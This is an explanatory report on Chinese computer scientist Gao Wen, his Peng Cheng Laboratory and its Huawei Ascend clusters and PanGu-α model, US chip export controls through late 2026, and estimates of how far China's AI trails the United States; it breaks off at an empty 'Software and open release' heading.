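# Gao Wen on AI Competition between China and the United States, Chip Export Controls and Self-Reliance

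## Gao Wen, his laboratory and the US chip controls

Gao Wen (高文) is a Chinese computer scientist and the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen that builds large computing systems for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2025 it extended the restrictions to almost anything American the laboratory might want to buy. Gao has spoken publicly about how far China trails the United States in AI and what Chinese institutions should do without American chips.

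His own research is in multimedia and computer vision, which covers how machines compress, transmit and interpret images and video. According to his Peking University staff page, *GAO Wen*, he took a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo in 1991 and holds a Boya Chair, a senior named professorship, at Peking University. China Daily's *Gao Wen* (2023), a biography published that May, adds that he was dean of the university's School of Information Science and Engineering, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (the country's highest honorary body for engineers) and a deputy to the 14th National People's Congress (the national legislature, 2023 to 2028). He was still an academy member and the laboratory's director on 13 September 2026, when Sun and Zheng (2026), in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*, reported on a talk he gave by video link to a forum in Shanghai.

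Gao also leads the working group that writes AVS, a family of Chinese video compression standards. The group was formed in 2002, when Chinese manufacturers were paying patent fees on the international standards. Gao had therefore spent years working to replace a foreign technology with a domestic one before the United States restricted AI chip exports.

On 31 October 2018 Gao lectured on AI to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. The party leadership holds these study sessions partly to learn and partly to signal its priorities to lower officials. Little of the lecture became public. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the report by the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on it, which says that Gao explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions. The rest of the report covers Xi Jinping's speech, including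 his demand that core AI technologies be "firmly grasped in our own hands". That line is evidence of Xi's view in 2018, not of Gao's advice, which Xinhua did not report. The invitation does show Gao's standing. The Politburo held no other study session on AI until 2025, as ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out. Gao also sat on the expert committee that the government formed in 2018 to help carry out its national AI plan.

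### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The two governments also paid for building it, according to *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese cyber ranges (simulated networks on which people practise attack and defence) by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划*, the laboratory's call for doctoral students, says that the central authorities approved its founding, counts it among the country's "national strategic" scientific forces, and puts the number of academicians on its staff at 31.

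The laboratory researches communications, cyberspace and what it calls network intelligence, but its more important role in the AI competition is supplying computing power to others. CSET counted 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies among the laboratory's partners, and MERICS reports that Huawei and Baidu have trained language models on its machines.

Huawei, the Shenzhen telecommunications and electronics company, is the laboratory's supplier and research partner as well as a customer. The laboratory's first large computing cluster, in 2019, ran on chips from the American company Nvidia (China Economic Review, *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*). Huawei jointly developed the second and supplied its processors, including chips from Ascend, its own family for AI work. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) covered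 the installation. In November 2023 Gao announced that the third would use a newer Ascend chip (Caixin, *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China*, 2023). The two organisations also share staff time and software. In April 2022 they formed a joint research team to improve Ascend-based clusters, according to *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022), an announcement by MindSpore, the Huawei project that makes the programming framework for those chips. A separate MERICS study describes them as partners in China Computing Net (C2NET), a planned network that would let users across the country draw on distant computing centres as they draw on the power grid.

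In May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only under licence. The laboratory turned from Nvidia to Huawei the following year, more than four years before the department added the laboratory to the same list.

### Why training needs many chips, and what the rules measure

A large model (大模型 in Chinese) is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers train on broad data such as text from the web. Language models are the best-known kind. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that people use to train and run AI models. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one:

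operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta published the figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. The model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models), and got about 400 trillion operations a second from each one. At that rate, a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta ran up to 16,384 of them together, which would cut the time to a little over two months.

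Using many chips saves time, but it is also necessary because the model does not fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80, so engineers have to split it across many accelerators. These exchange intermediate results at every step of training, and a chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic. A cluster's performance therefore depends on the speed of its chips, of the links between them and of the memory that feeds them.

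American officials have written controls on all of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, measures arithmetic speed by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. This puts chips that calculate at different precisions on one scale. Nvidia's A100, the standard accelerator of 2020 to 2022, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992.

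### The controls from 2022 to late 2026

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for selling China any chip that reached a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. The same package restricted chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for Chinese factories to produce a substitute. Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, which it could legally sell to China because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions.

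BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and it added a test of performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip) for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The density test stops a manufacturer from selling the same compute as a larger number of small chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an accelerator. Huawei's Ascend chips also need this memory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them in the Chinese chip industry.

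A year later, in December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls by clearing the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 2023 threshold. The Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

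House records list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China from December 2025 through May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter it reported in November. With the same report, it ended the shipments and removed Chinese data-centre revenue from its forecast, although no new ban on the H200 forced it to, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.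 Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, said "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that in the same week, just as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi, BIS issued a rule limiting rented compute, which had let Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centres outside China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), from 19 November 2026 exporters need a licence to supply data centres that could give substantial computing capacity to organisations with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Unless BIS approves more, these organisations may use at most 12 million TPP at one site or across linked sites. That is roughly 760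 H200s, or less than a twentieth of the capacity Meta used for Llama 3.1.

The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). As of 20 November, Washington still permitted H200 sales under licence, but Nvidia had stopped making the chips, and it was becoming harder to get around the controls through foreign data centres.

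### The laboratory on the Entity List

All these rules apply to particular kinds of chip regardless of who in China buys them, whereas the measure against Gao's laboratory applies to the laboratory itself, whatever goods it is buying. The measure took effect on 6 January 2025, two weeks before the Biden administration left office. The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), in volume 90 of the Federal Register.

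A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It must have "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS can publish its decisions as a final rule without prior notice or public comment, as it did here when it added 13 organisations, 11 of them Chinese. The laboratory's entry gives five alternative names, as well as addresses in Shenzhen and Harbin.

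The terms are about as strict as the list allows. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring within China any item subject to the US export regulations needs a licence if the laboratory is a party to the deal, and officials review applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement covers accelerators as well as ordinary servers, measuring instruments and commercial design software that other Chinese buyers can often get without a licence. Goods already on their way had until 5 February 2025 to arrive. Published open-source software falls outside the regulations, so the laboratory kept access to the free programming tools that most AI research relies on.

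BIS gave its reasons for seven Chinese organisations as a group, saying that they had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization" and had "demonstrable ties to activities of concern". The activities it named were work on hypersonic weapons, the design and simulation of hypersonic vehicles, the use of proprietary programs to simulate weapons and the damage they do, and other help for military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian research to military use.

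BIS did not say which of the seven had done which of these things, although in the same notice it accused one company by name of supplying the Chinese military with precision-guided missiles. Four of the other six are optics institutes or optics companies, and nothing in the notice connects Peng Cheng Laboratory specifically with hypersonic flight. BIS did not mention AI, large models or Huawei in its reasons. The committee may well have had the laboratory's computing clusters in mind, but this is a guess.

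Before the listing, outside researchers had documented military connections of a somewhat different sort. CSET found that the laboratory's research partners included the National University of Defense Technology and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state company that makes missiles. From these partnerships, and from the involvement of a professor who runs a laboratory affiliated with the Chinese military, CSET inferred that the armed forces may use the cyber range at Gao's laboratory to practise offensive operations. MERICS takes a similar view. The partnership with a missile maker makes a weapons connection plausible, but CSET's inference is about hacking, and neither institute shows what work, if any, the laboratory did on weapons.

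The December 2025 opening of H200 sales to China did not lift any of these restrictions. The known buyers were commercial companies, and the laboratory's own listing would still have been an obstacle to a sale.

Gao therefore speaks about chip controls as the head of an organisation that the United States has singled out and that builds the Chinese alternative. Both roles give him first-hand knowledge and a stake in the issue. The case for spending public money on Ascend clusters is stronger if American chips are out of reach, but it also depends on those clusters appearing to succeed, so he has some reason to stress both the harm the controls do and how well his engineers cope. He is also a legislator and the director of a state laboratory in a country whose government has made technological self-reliance (科技自立自强) official policy. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China’s Drive Toward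 Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, found China pursuing that aim at every level of AI technology.

The date of a remark also matters. Before 6 January 2025, Gao was describing controls on a class of chips and on his main supplier, when his laboratory could still buy most other American goods. Any later remarks come from the director of a listed institution.

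## Where Gao sees China behind, and what he says the controls do

Gao was treating compute as a basic requirement of large models well before the United States restricted AI accelerators. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides for the United Nations programme AI for Good, Gao (2020) listed what Peng Cheng Laboratory was offering other researchers: enough computing power to train large models, enough data (with protection for it) and models released as open source. He was describing one laboratory's services, so the slides are weak evidence of where he thought China was behind, but they do show which inputs he thought mattered.

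He made a similar point after OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush to build language models. The abstract of a seminar he gave in Hong Kong in May 2024, published by the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), attributes the steady improvement of large models to a "strong foundation of computing power". It also describes the 200-billion-parameter version of his laboratory's model, PCL Mind, as being at the "international advanced level". That phrase is the laboratory's description of its own model and doesn't refer to a specific test or rival.

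Gao assessed the country as a whole on 24 February 2025 in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. His laboratory had been added to the Entity List seven weeks earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones, five weeks earlier. The full Chinese text, reposted by the chip-industry site Laoyaoba, has one sentence on strengths and weaknesses. Gao wrote that China had clear advantages in policy support, data and opportunities to apply AI, but still faced "relatively large challenges" in theoretical innovation, compute and talent. Overall, he placed China in the world's "first echelon".

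That phrase puts China in the leading group but doesn't specify its position there. Elsewhere in the article Gao wrote that the United States was using policy to consolidate its "leading advantage", so he evidently thought the Americans were ahead. He did not give the size of the gap in months or years.

Gao attributed DeepSeek's success to its cheaper training and its open release, which let other developers build on the model. In the same article he called advanced compute an increasingly important support for winning the initiative in global technological competition and asked for more of it, whereas some foreign commentators took R1 to mean that large quantities of chips mattered less than people had believed.

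### The argument of the People's Daily article

In *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of the article, Gao argues that technological strength is the core of a country's overall strength. He calls AI "a strategic high ground in great power competition" because it is driving the current round of technological change. He says a country that takes the lead gains a firmer basis for stability and prosperity at home, as well as "discourse power", a Chinese political term for the ability to shape international debates and rules.

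Later in the article, he says the world is moving from weak AI, which handles particular tasks, to strong AI, his usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that whoever makes that breakthrough first will control the direction of later development. He concludes that China must speed up its work on AI, keep the core technologies in its own hands and replace foreign chips and algorithms with domestic ones.

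Gao's last step, from the importance of AI to the need for self-reliance, follows only if foreign suppliers might stop selling, which he doesn't say. A country could in principle lead in AI while buying its chips abroad, and Chinese companies trained many of their models on Nvidia hardware. The US controls are the obvious evidence that sales might stop, and Gao's own laboratory had just lost access to most American goods. But he mentions neither the controls nor his laboratory's listing. Readers of the People's Daily probably knew about them already, and he or the editors may also have preferred not to dwell on the country's vulnerability.

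Rivalry is only the first of four reasons Gao gives for developing AI. The others are economic growth, better public services and help with problems such as climate change and disease. He also recommends closer cooperation with leading foreign AI companies, which suggests that he does not want to cut China off from the outside world.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Gao's personal opinion. The article's subtitle presents it as a study of Xi Jinping's "important expositions" on AI, and Gao opens with Xi's words and returns to them in the sections on China's prospects and policy. Party organisations used the article as political study material. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a guide to political study in May for staff and students, put it first among the optional readings, after a required list made up almost entirely of Xi's speeches and activities.

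Gao's assessment of China's position was also close to the official one. At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, according to Xinhua, Xi listed abundant data, a complete industrial system, wide scope for applications and a huge market as China's strengths. He saw weaknesses in basic theory and in "key core technologies", and he told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. Gao had published two months earlier, so both men were probably drawing on an assessment already common in Chinese policy circles. Gao's version differs in naming compute and talent outright.

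Chinese academicians do have some choice of emphasis, though, and official policy does not seem to have obliged Gao to put great-power competition first. Wang Jian, who like Gao belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued in an interview during the March 2026 political meetings in Beijing for paying less attention to the contest with the United States. China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) reported his view that the better question is which country's AI contributes more to the world, and that China can do well on that measure through open-source models. An interview allows more freedom than an essay on the leader's thought, so the contrast proves little about what Gao would say in private.

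### How far behind China is

In March 2024, soon after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, Xu Jiuping estimated that China was more than a year behind the United States. Xu is a professor at Sichuan University and a member of China's top political advisory body. Chen and Zhang (2024) report in the Global Times article *中美人工智能发展各有什么优势* that he stressed money and people. American AI companies attracted $70 billion in venture investment in 2023, compared with $15 billion for Chinese ones, and a 2022 ranking of influential AI researchers had 1,146 entries from the United States and 232 from China.

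An executive named Zeng, whose company works on chips and operating systems, gave the advisory body a gloomier view at the same session. SCMP's *China’s top advisory body told AI gap with US is widening* (2024) quoted Zeng as saying that neither creating more uses for information technology nor making breakthroughs in particular technologies would solve the problems in developing it. This is in some tension with Gao's list, which includes applications as one of China's three advantages. In an interview published as Guancha's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a specialist in US affairs at Fudan University, also counted applying and commercialising AI among the challenges China still has to meet.

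DeepSeek made the pessimists of 2024 look wrong for a while. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, R1 led people to reconsider where the two countries stood, and DeepSeek's iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week of R1's release. Yet in July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported that Liang blamed a lack of computing power and did not think talent was the main problem. Gao agrees with Liang about computing power but differs, at least in emphasis, about talent.

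More recent estimates seem to conflict. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the smallest on record, and reported that more Chinese developers were now matching DeepSeek's advances. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed cited export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

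Both could be right, because a percentage and a number of months measure different things. If the best American score on some test rises by 0.5% a month, a Chinese model that is 3% behind and improves at the same rate needs six months to reach today's American score. If both improve by only 0.2% a month, perhaps because the test has become too easy for the best models, the Chinese model needs 15 months. A small percentage gap could therefore match any figure in Liang's range.

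The sources of these figures also have reasons to slant them. A state newspaper has an interest in good news, and the head of a company short of chips has an interest in attributing its position to the shortage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* goes further and expects China to strategically hide both its weaknesses and its strengths. A lag of between six and 18 months seems the most credible estimate for 2026, mainly because Liang was admitting something unwelcome about his own industry. Gao's phrase "first echelon" is loose enough to fit that estimate and most others.

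### What the controls do to Chinese developers

Gao called compute a challenge in 2025 but didn't give a cause. No direct remark by him on how the controls affect Chinese large models has been found, although he may well have made one in a lecture or at the legislature's annual session. The rest of this section therefore compares other people's evidence with what he wrote about compute, costs and domestic chips.

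The simplest claim about the controls is that they slow Chinese developers down. A company uses accelerators both to train its next model and to answer users of its current one, so a shortage forces it to choose between the two. Fortune (2024), citing The Information, reported that Chinese companies were rationing their services in June of that year. The video platform Kuaishou limited how many people could test Kling, its video generator, and the start-up Moonshot AI warned its chatbot's users that computing power might run short at busy times. Liang's complaint two years later suggests that the shortage persisted.

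Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, disagrees. In June 2025 he played down the controls and pointed to China's energy supply, its telecommunications networks and how quickly its factories were adopting AI, according to Caixin's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back* (2025). These advantages help China use AI, but they do not replace the accelerators needed to train it. Huawei also sells Chinese alternatives to the restricted chips, so Ren has a strong reason to reassure customers about them.

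DeepSeek provides better evidence that developers can work around a shortage. V3, the model on which it built R1, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any given token. Gao mentions this technique, known as sparsity, among the recent advances that have made models cheaper. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, counting only the active parameters. That is less than a tenth of the total for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek used 2,048 accelerators, an eighth of Meta's number.

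However, those accelerators were Nvidia H800s, an export model of the same kind as the A800. DeepSeek showed how much good engineers could do with fewer American chips, but not that they could manage without any. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them on much larger clusters. Efficiency helps a developer that is short of chips keep competing, but it is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

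Gao wrote in 2025 that training was becoming cheaper, and it does take less compute than before to reach a given level of performance. But the controls affect the price and quality of each unit of compute. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* found that scarcer chips could make training prohibitively expensive, especially for start-ups, and that less powerful equipment adds economic and energy costs. Falling training costs therefore don't prove that the controls are harmless, since costs might have fallen further without them.

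The effect on software is less direct. MERICS reported a long-standing fear in China that Washington would extend the controls to open-source tools such as PyTorch, an American framework used by researchers around the world to build their models. MERICS thought this unlikely. But losing Nvidia's chips also creates a software problem, as Chen (2023) pointed out in *The AI Lockout*. Developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. When they change chips, they have to convert that code and debug it again.

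This is still a problem in 2026. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, published in the journal of Gao's academy, describe China's software for large-scale computing as incomplete and highly dependent. They list it as a main challenge alongside supply-chain risk, hardware bottlenecks, energy and network security. In his article, Gao likewise counts the joint development of AI hardware and software for industry among the technologies where China falls short.

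Access to American models has also become less certain. Kumar and Sahu, in *Where Are They Now*, describe a 2026 US directive that cut foreigners off overnight from one of the most advanced American language models. Such an order could hurt a Chinese developer that distills American models, even if it has plenty of chips. In the Guancha interview, Cai warned that more pressure could backfire on Washington because Chinese companies would stop chasing closed American models and compete to lead the world in open-source ones.

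The claim that the controls encourage domestic substitutes fits Gao's programme best. He noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were supplying a growing share of the country's compute, and he wanted that share to grow further. MERICS agrees that US policy turned an old Chinese ambition into a necessity. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in processing power and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written after President Trump announced the sale of H200s to China in December 2025, McGuire argued that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay.

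People who think the controls work and people who think they have failed often cite the same facts. If Chinese models are about a year behind, that may be because of the controls, or because American companies started earlier and had several times as much money, as Xu pointed out in 2024. If the gap has narrowed, the controls may have failed, or they may have kept it from closing completely. Nobody can observe how China would have done with unrestricted access to chips. The best evidence that the controls have an effect is that developers say a lack of compute holds them back. Liang said this in 2026, as did companies that were rationing their services in 2024.

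Even a severe national chip shortage may not hold back every developer equally. *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will respond by gathering its AI chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can train models nearly as good as the American ones. The result would then depend on how many chips China has, who gets them and how well they work together.

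## Domestic chips and shared computing as the response

Gao's laboratory tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. It builds clusters of Huawei's Ascend processors, programs them with Huawei's software and trains large models on them. It also gives away models and code, and is linking its machines to other computing centres across China.

### The Cloud Brain clusters

The laboratory calls its clusters Peng Cheng Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑) I, II and III. The first, which used Nvidia chips, had a peak speed of 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion operations a second. The second reached 1,000 petaflops in 2020, and the third should reach 16,000 when complete, according to Nanfang Daily's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026).

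Gao described Cloud Brain II in his slides for AI for Good, which he must have finished in June 2021 or later because they include results from that month. The cluster has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, each with a peak of 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a combined peak of 1.05 exaflops (1,050 petaflops). The engineers also raised the data connections from two lines of 25 gigabits a second to two of 100, and doubled the relative capacity of the network between groups of machines.

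The extra network capacity seems to have helped. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times training runs, 1,024 of the laboratory's Ascends trained the image classifier ResNet-50 in 0.65 minutes, and 1,024 Nvidia A100s took 0.58. The A100 has a 22% higher peak speed, but the Ascends took only 12% longer. Gao's slides also rank the laboratory first on a language task with 256 chips, although the Nvidia result used for comparison is from an earlier round. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters and fits easily on one chip, so neither result is much evidence of performance on large models.

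Chinese news reports usually describe Cloud Brain II as entirely domestic. The cluster used no American processors, but it depended on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactured the Huawei-designed Ascend 910 until US sanctions stopped it from making chips for Huawei in 2020.

Cloud Brain III is behind schedule. In November 2023, when Gao said that it would use the Ascend 910C, the laboratory expected it to be "probably" the largest AI computing platform in the world, according to Caixin. China Economic Review reported that it was due to open between late 2024 and early 2025. The laboratory did not put 10,000 petaflops into trial operation until October 2026, according to the infrastructure-news site Ruisi's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026).

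None of these reports gives the numerical precision for the petaflops figure. If it is 16 bits, Cloud Brain III, once finished, will match about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s on paper, roughly the size of the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. According to McGuire, by December 2025 the American company xAI was running a data centre equivalent to about 275,000 H200s. Cloud Brain III would have about 6% of that capacity, since the H200 calculates as fast as the H100.

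Pengcheng Cloud Brain III came first in June 2026 on IO500, which ranks large systems by how fast they read and write files, as Cailian Press reported in *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). Fast storage helps engineers save a long training run and restart it after a failure, but it does not speed up the arithmetic.

### PanGu-α and the models after it

The best-documented model from these machines is PanGu-α, which Zeng, Ren and colleagues trained on the kind of chip used in Cloud Brain II (*PanGu-α*, 2021). Gao is not a named author of the paper. The largest version had 207 billion parameters, against 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, and the team believed PanGu-α was the largest Chinese language model at the time.

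The team filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes, about two-thirds of it from web pages and over a quarter from e-books. They discarded web pages in which fewer than 60% of the characters were Chinese or which contained more than three of 724 "sensitive words".

The model took up about 750 gigabytes, while AI chips then held 30 to 40. Zeng and colleagues therefore split its 64 layers into 16 groups of four and assigned each group to one server. Within each server, eight chips shared the work of each layer. One copy of the model occupied 128 chips, and 16 copies ran in parallel on different text, using 2,048 chips in all.

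The engineers put chips that share a layer in the same server, where connections are fastest, because these chips exchange data constantly. The 16 copies need to combine their results only at each training step, and they can do much of this over the slower links between racks while the chips continue calculating.

MindSpore, Huawei's programming framework, handled the splitting. A developer marks how to divide each operation, and the software works out what data the chips must exchange and adds the code to exchange it. Without such a tool, every team moving to Ascend would have to write this code itself.

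The team tested the largest version of PanGu-α less thoroughly than the smaller ones. It compared the 2.6-billion-parameter version with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size, on 16 language tasks. PanGu-α did better on at least 11 without worked examples in the prompt, and on 14 with several examples. A 13-billion-parameter version usually did better still. For the 207-billion-parameter version, the team published sample texts and a perplexity score, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It scored 15.6, compared with 17.7 for the 13-billion version and 19.3 for the smallest.

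Zeng and colleagues wrote that all three models were under-trained, since their errors were still falling when training stopped. They judged about 90% of the large model's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, but found irrelevant or illogical sentences in its longer answers. PanGu-α is good evidence that engineers could run a very large training job on Ascend chips in 2021, but only weak evidence that the resulting model was as good as GPT-3.

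Its successor is PengCheng Mind (鹏城脑海), which MERICS describes as the laboratory's own open-source language model, built on MindSpore. The version Gao presented in Hong Kong in 2024 was about as large as PanGu-α had been three years earlier. Neither MERICS nor the abstract of his talk gives test scores, so it is hard to tell how much better it was.

### How long a training run takes

PanGu-α also shows what a weaker chip costs in time. The paper doesn't state how many tokens the large model processed in total, so this example assumes one pass through the 258.5 billion tokens in its training mix. Some sources were in fact repeated and others left unfinished, and the real total may be quite different. The common estimate of six operations per parameter per token then gives:

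6 × 207 billion × 258.5 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations

No cluster runs at its peak speed for long. Huawei later reported reaching about 30% of peak on a run with roughly 6,000 Ascends, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. With that share, the cluster's useful speed is:

2,048 chips × 256 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 operations a second

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about two million seconds, or 24 days. The team moved the job to 1,024 chips midway, which would double the time for the remaining work.

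The table repeats the sum with other chips. It uses rounded 16-bit peak speeds and keeps everything else the same.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Training time with 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 256 | 24 days |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 19 days |
| Ascend 910C | about 800 | 8 days |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 12 days |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 2,500 | 2.4 days |

The laboratory would have trained PanGu-α five days faster on Nvidia's standard chip. Nvidia's GB300 is three times as fast as Huawei's 910C and five times as fast as Huawei's 950DT, due in late 2026.

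The 950DT looks like a step backwards from the 910C, and McGuire suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. But unlike the 910C, the 950DT can calculate directly with 8-bit numbers, which doubles its speed to about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Developers who train at 8 bits, as DeepSeek does, would benefit from this, though they would get the same doubling from the GB300.

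Using 30% for every chip probably favors Huawei. After allowing for failures and communication delays, Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as either Ascend. The ratio is only about three to one for answering users' questions, because that work depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

### Huawei's case for large clusters

Huawei admits that its individual chips are weaker. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* on 18 September 2025, rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company would meet demand with large clusters of chips that factories in mainland China can make, as Verdict reported. Each cluster is built from SuperPoDs, groups of chips with links fast enough for them to work as one computer. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 Ascend chips, and Huawei plans to combine SuperPoDs into a "SuperCluster" of more than 500,000 chips, according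 to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025).

Huawei expects an Atlas 950 SuperPoD to have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144 system, according to Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025). The Nvidia system has 72 chip packages and the SuperPoD has 114 times as many Ascend chips, so each Nvidia package would have about as much computing power as 17 Ascends.

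The strategy depends on volume, but McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, the total computing power of its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. McGuire's middle estimate for 2026 includes 500,000 chips of the 950 series, so a single SuperCluster would use all of them. McGuire favours the controls but deliberately makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

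Huawei has started to deliver, though on a smaller scale. In July 2026 it exhibited a working Ascend 950 system of 1,024 chips that runs at one exaflops at 8-bit precision, according to Yang (2026) in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. An executive at Moore Threads, a Chinese rival, told Yang at the same exhibition that demand for compute exceeded supply.

The strongest evidence for Huawei's argument is the claim by Meituan, a large Chinese internet company, that it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Only about 48 billion parameters are active at a time, so the run took roughly 10^25 operations, about 30 times the PanGu-α example. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and thinks the chips were probably older Ascends, but ranks the model below the best American ones. Cunningham estimates that a training run the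 size of Kimi K3's, a stronger Chinese model, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

McGuire is probably right that China cannot match America's total computing power, and Huawei is right that a developer with enough Ascend chips can train a large model. But concentrating chips in one cluster leaves fewer for experiments, and Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model.

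### Software and open release

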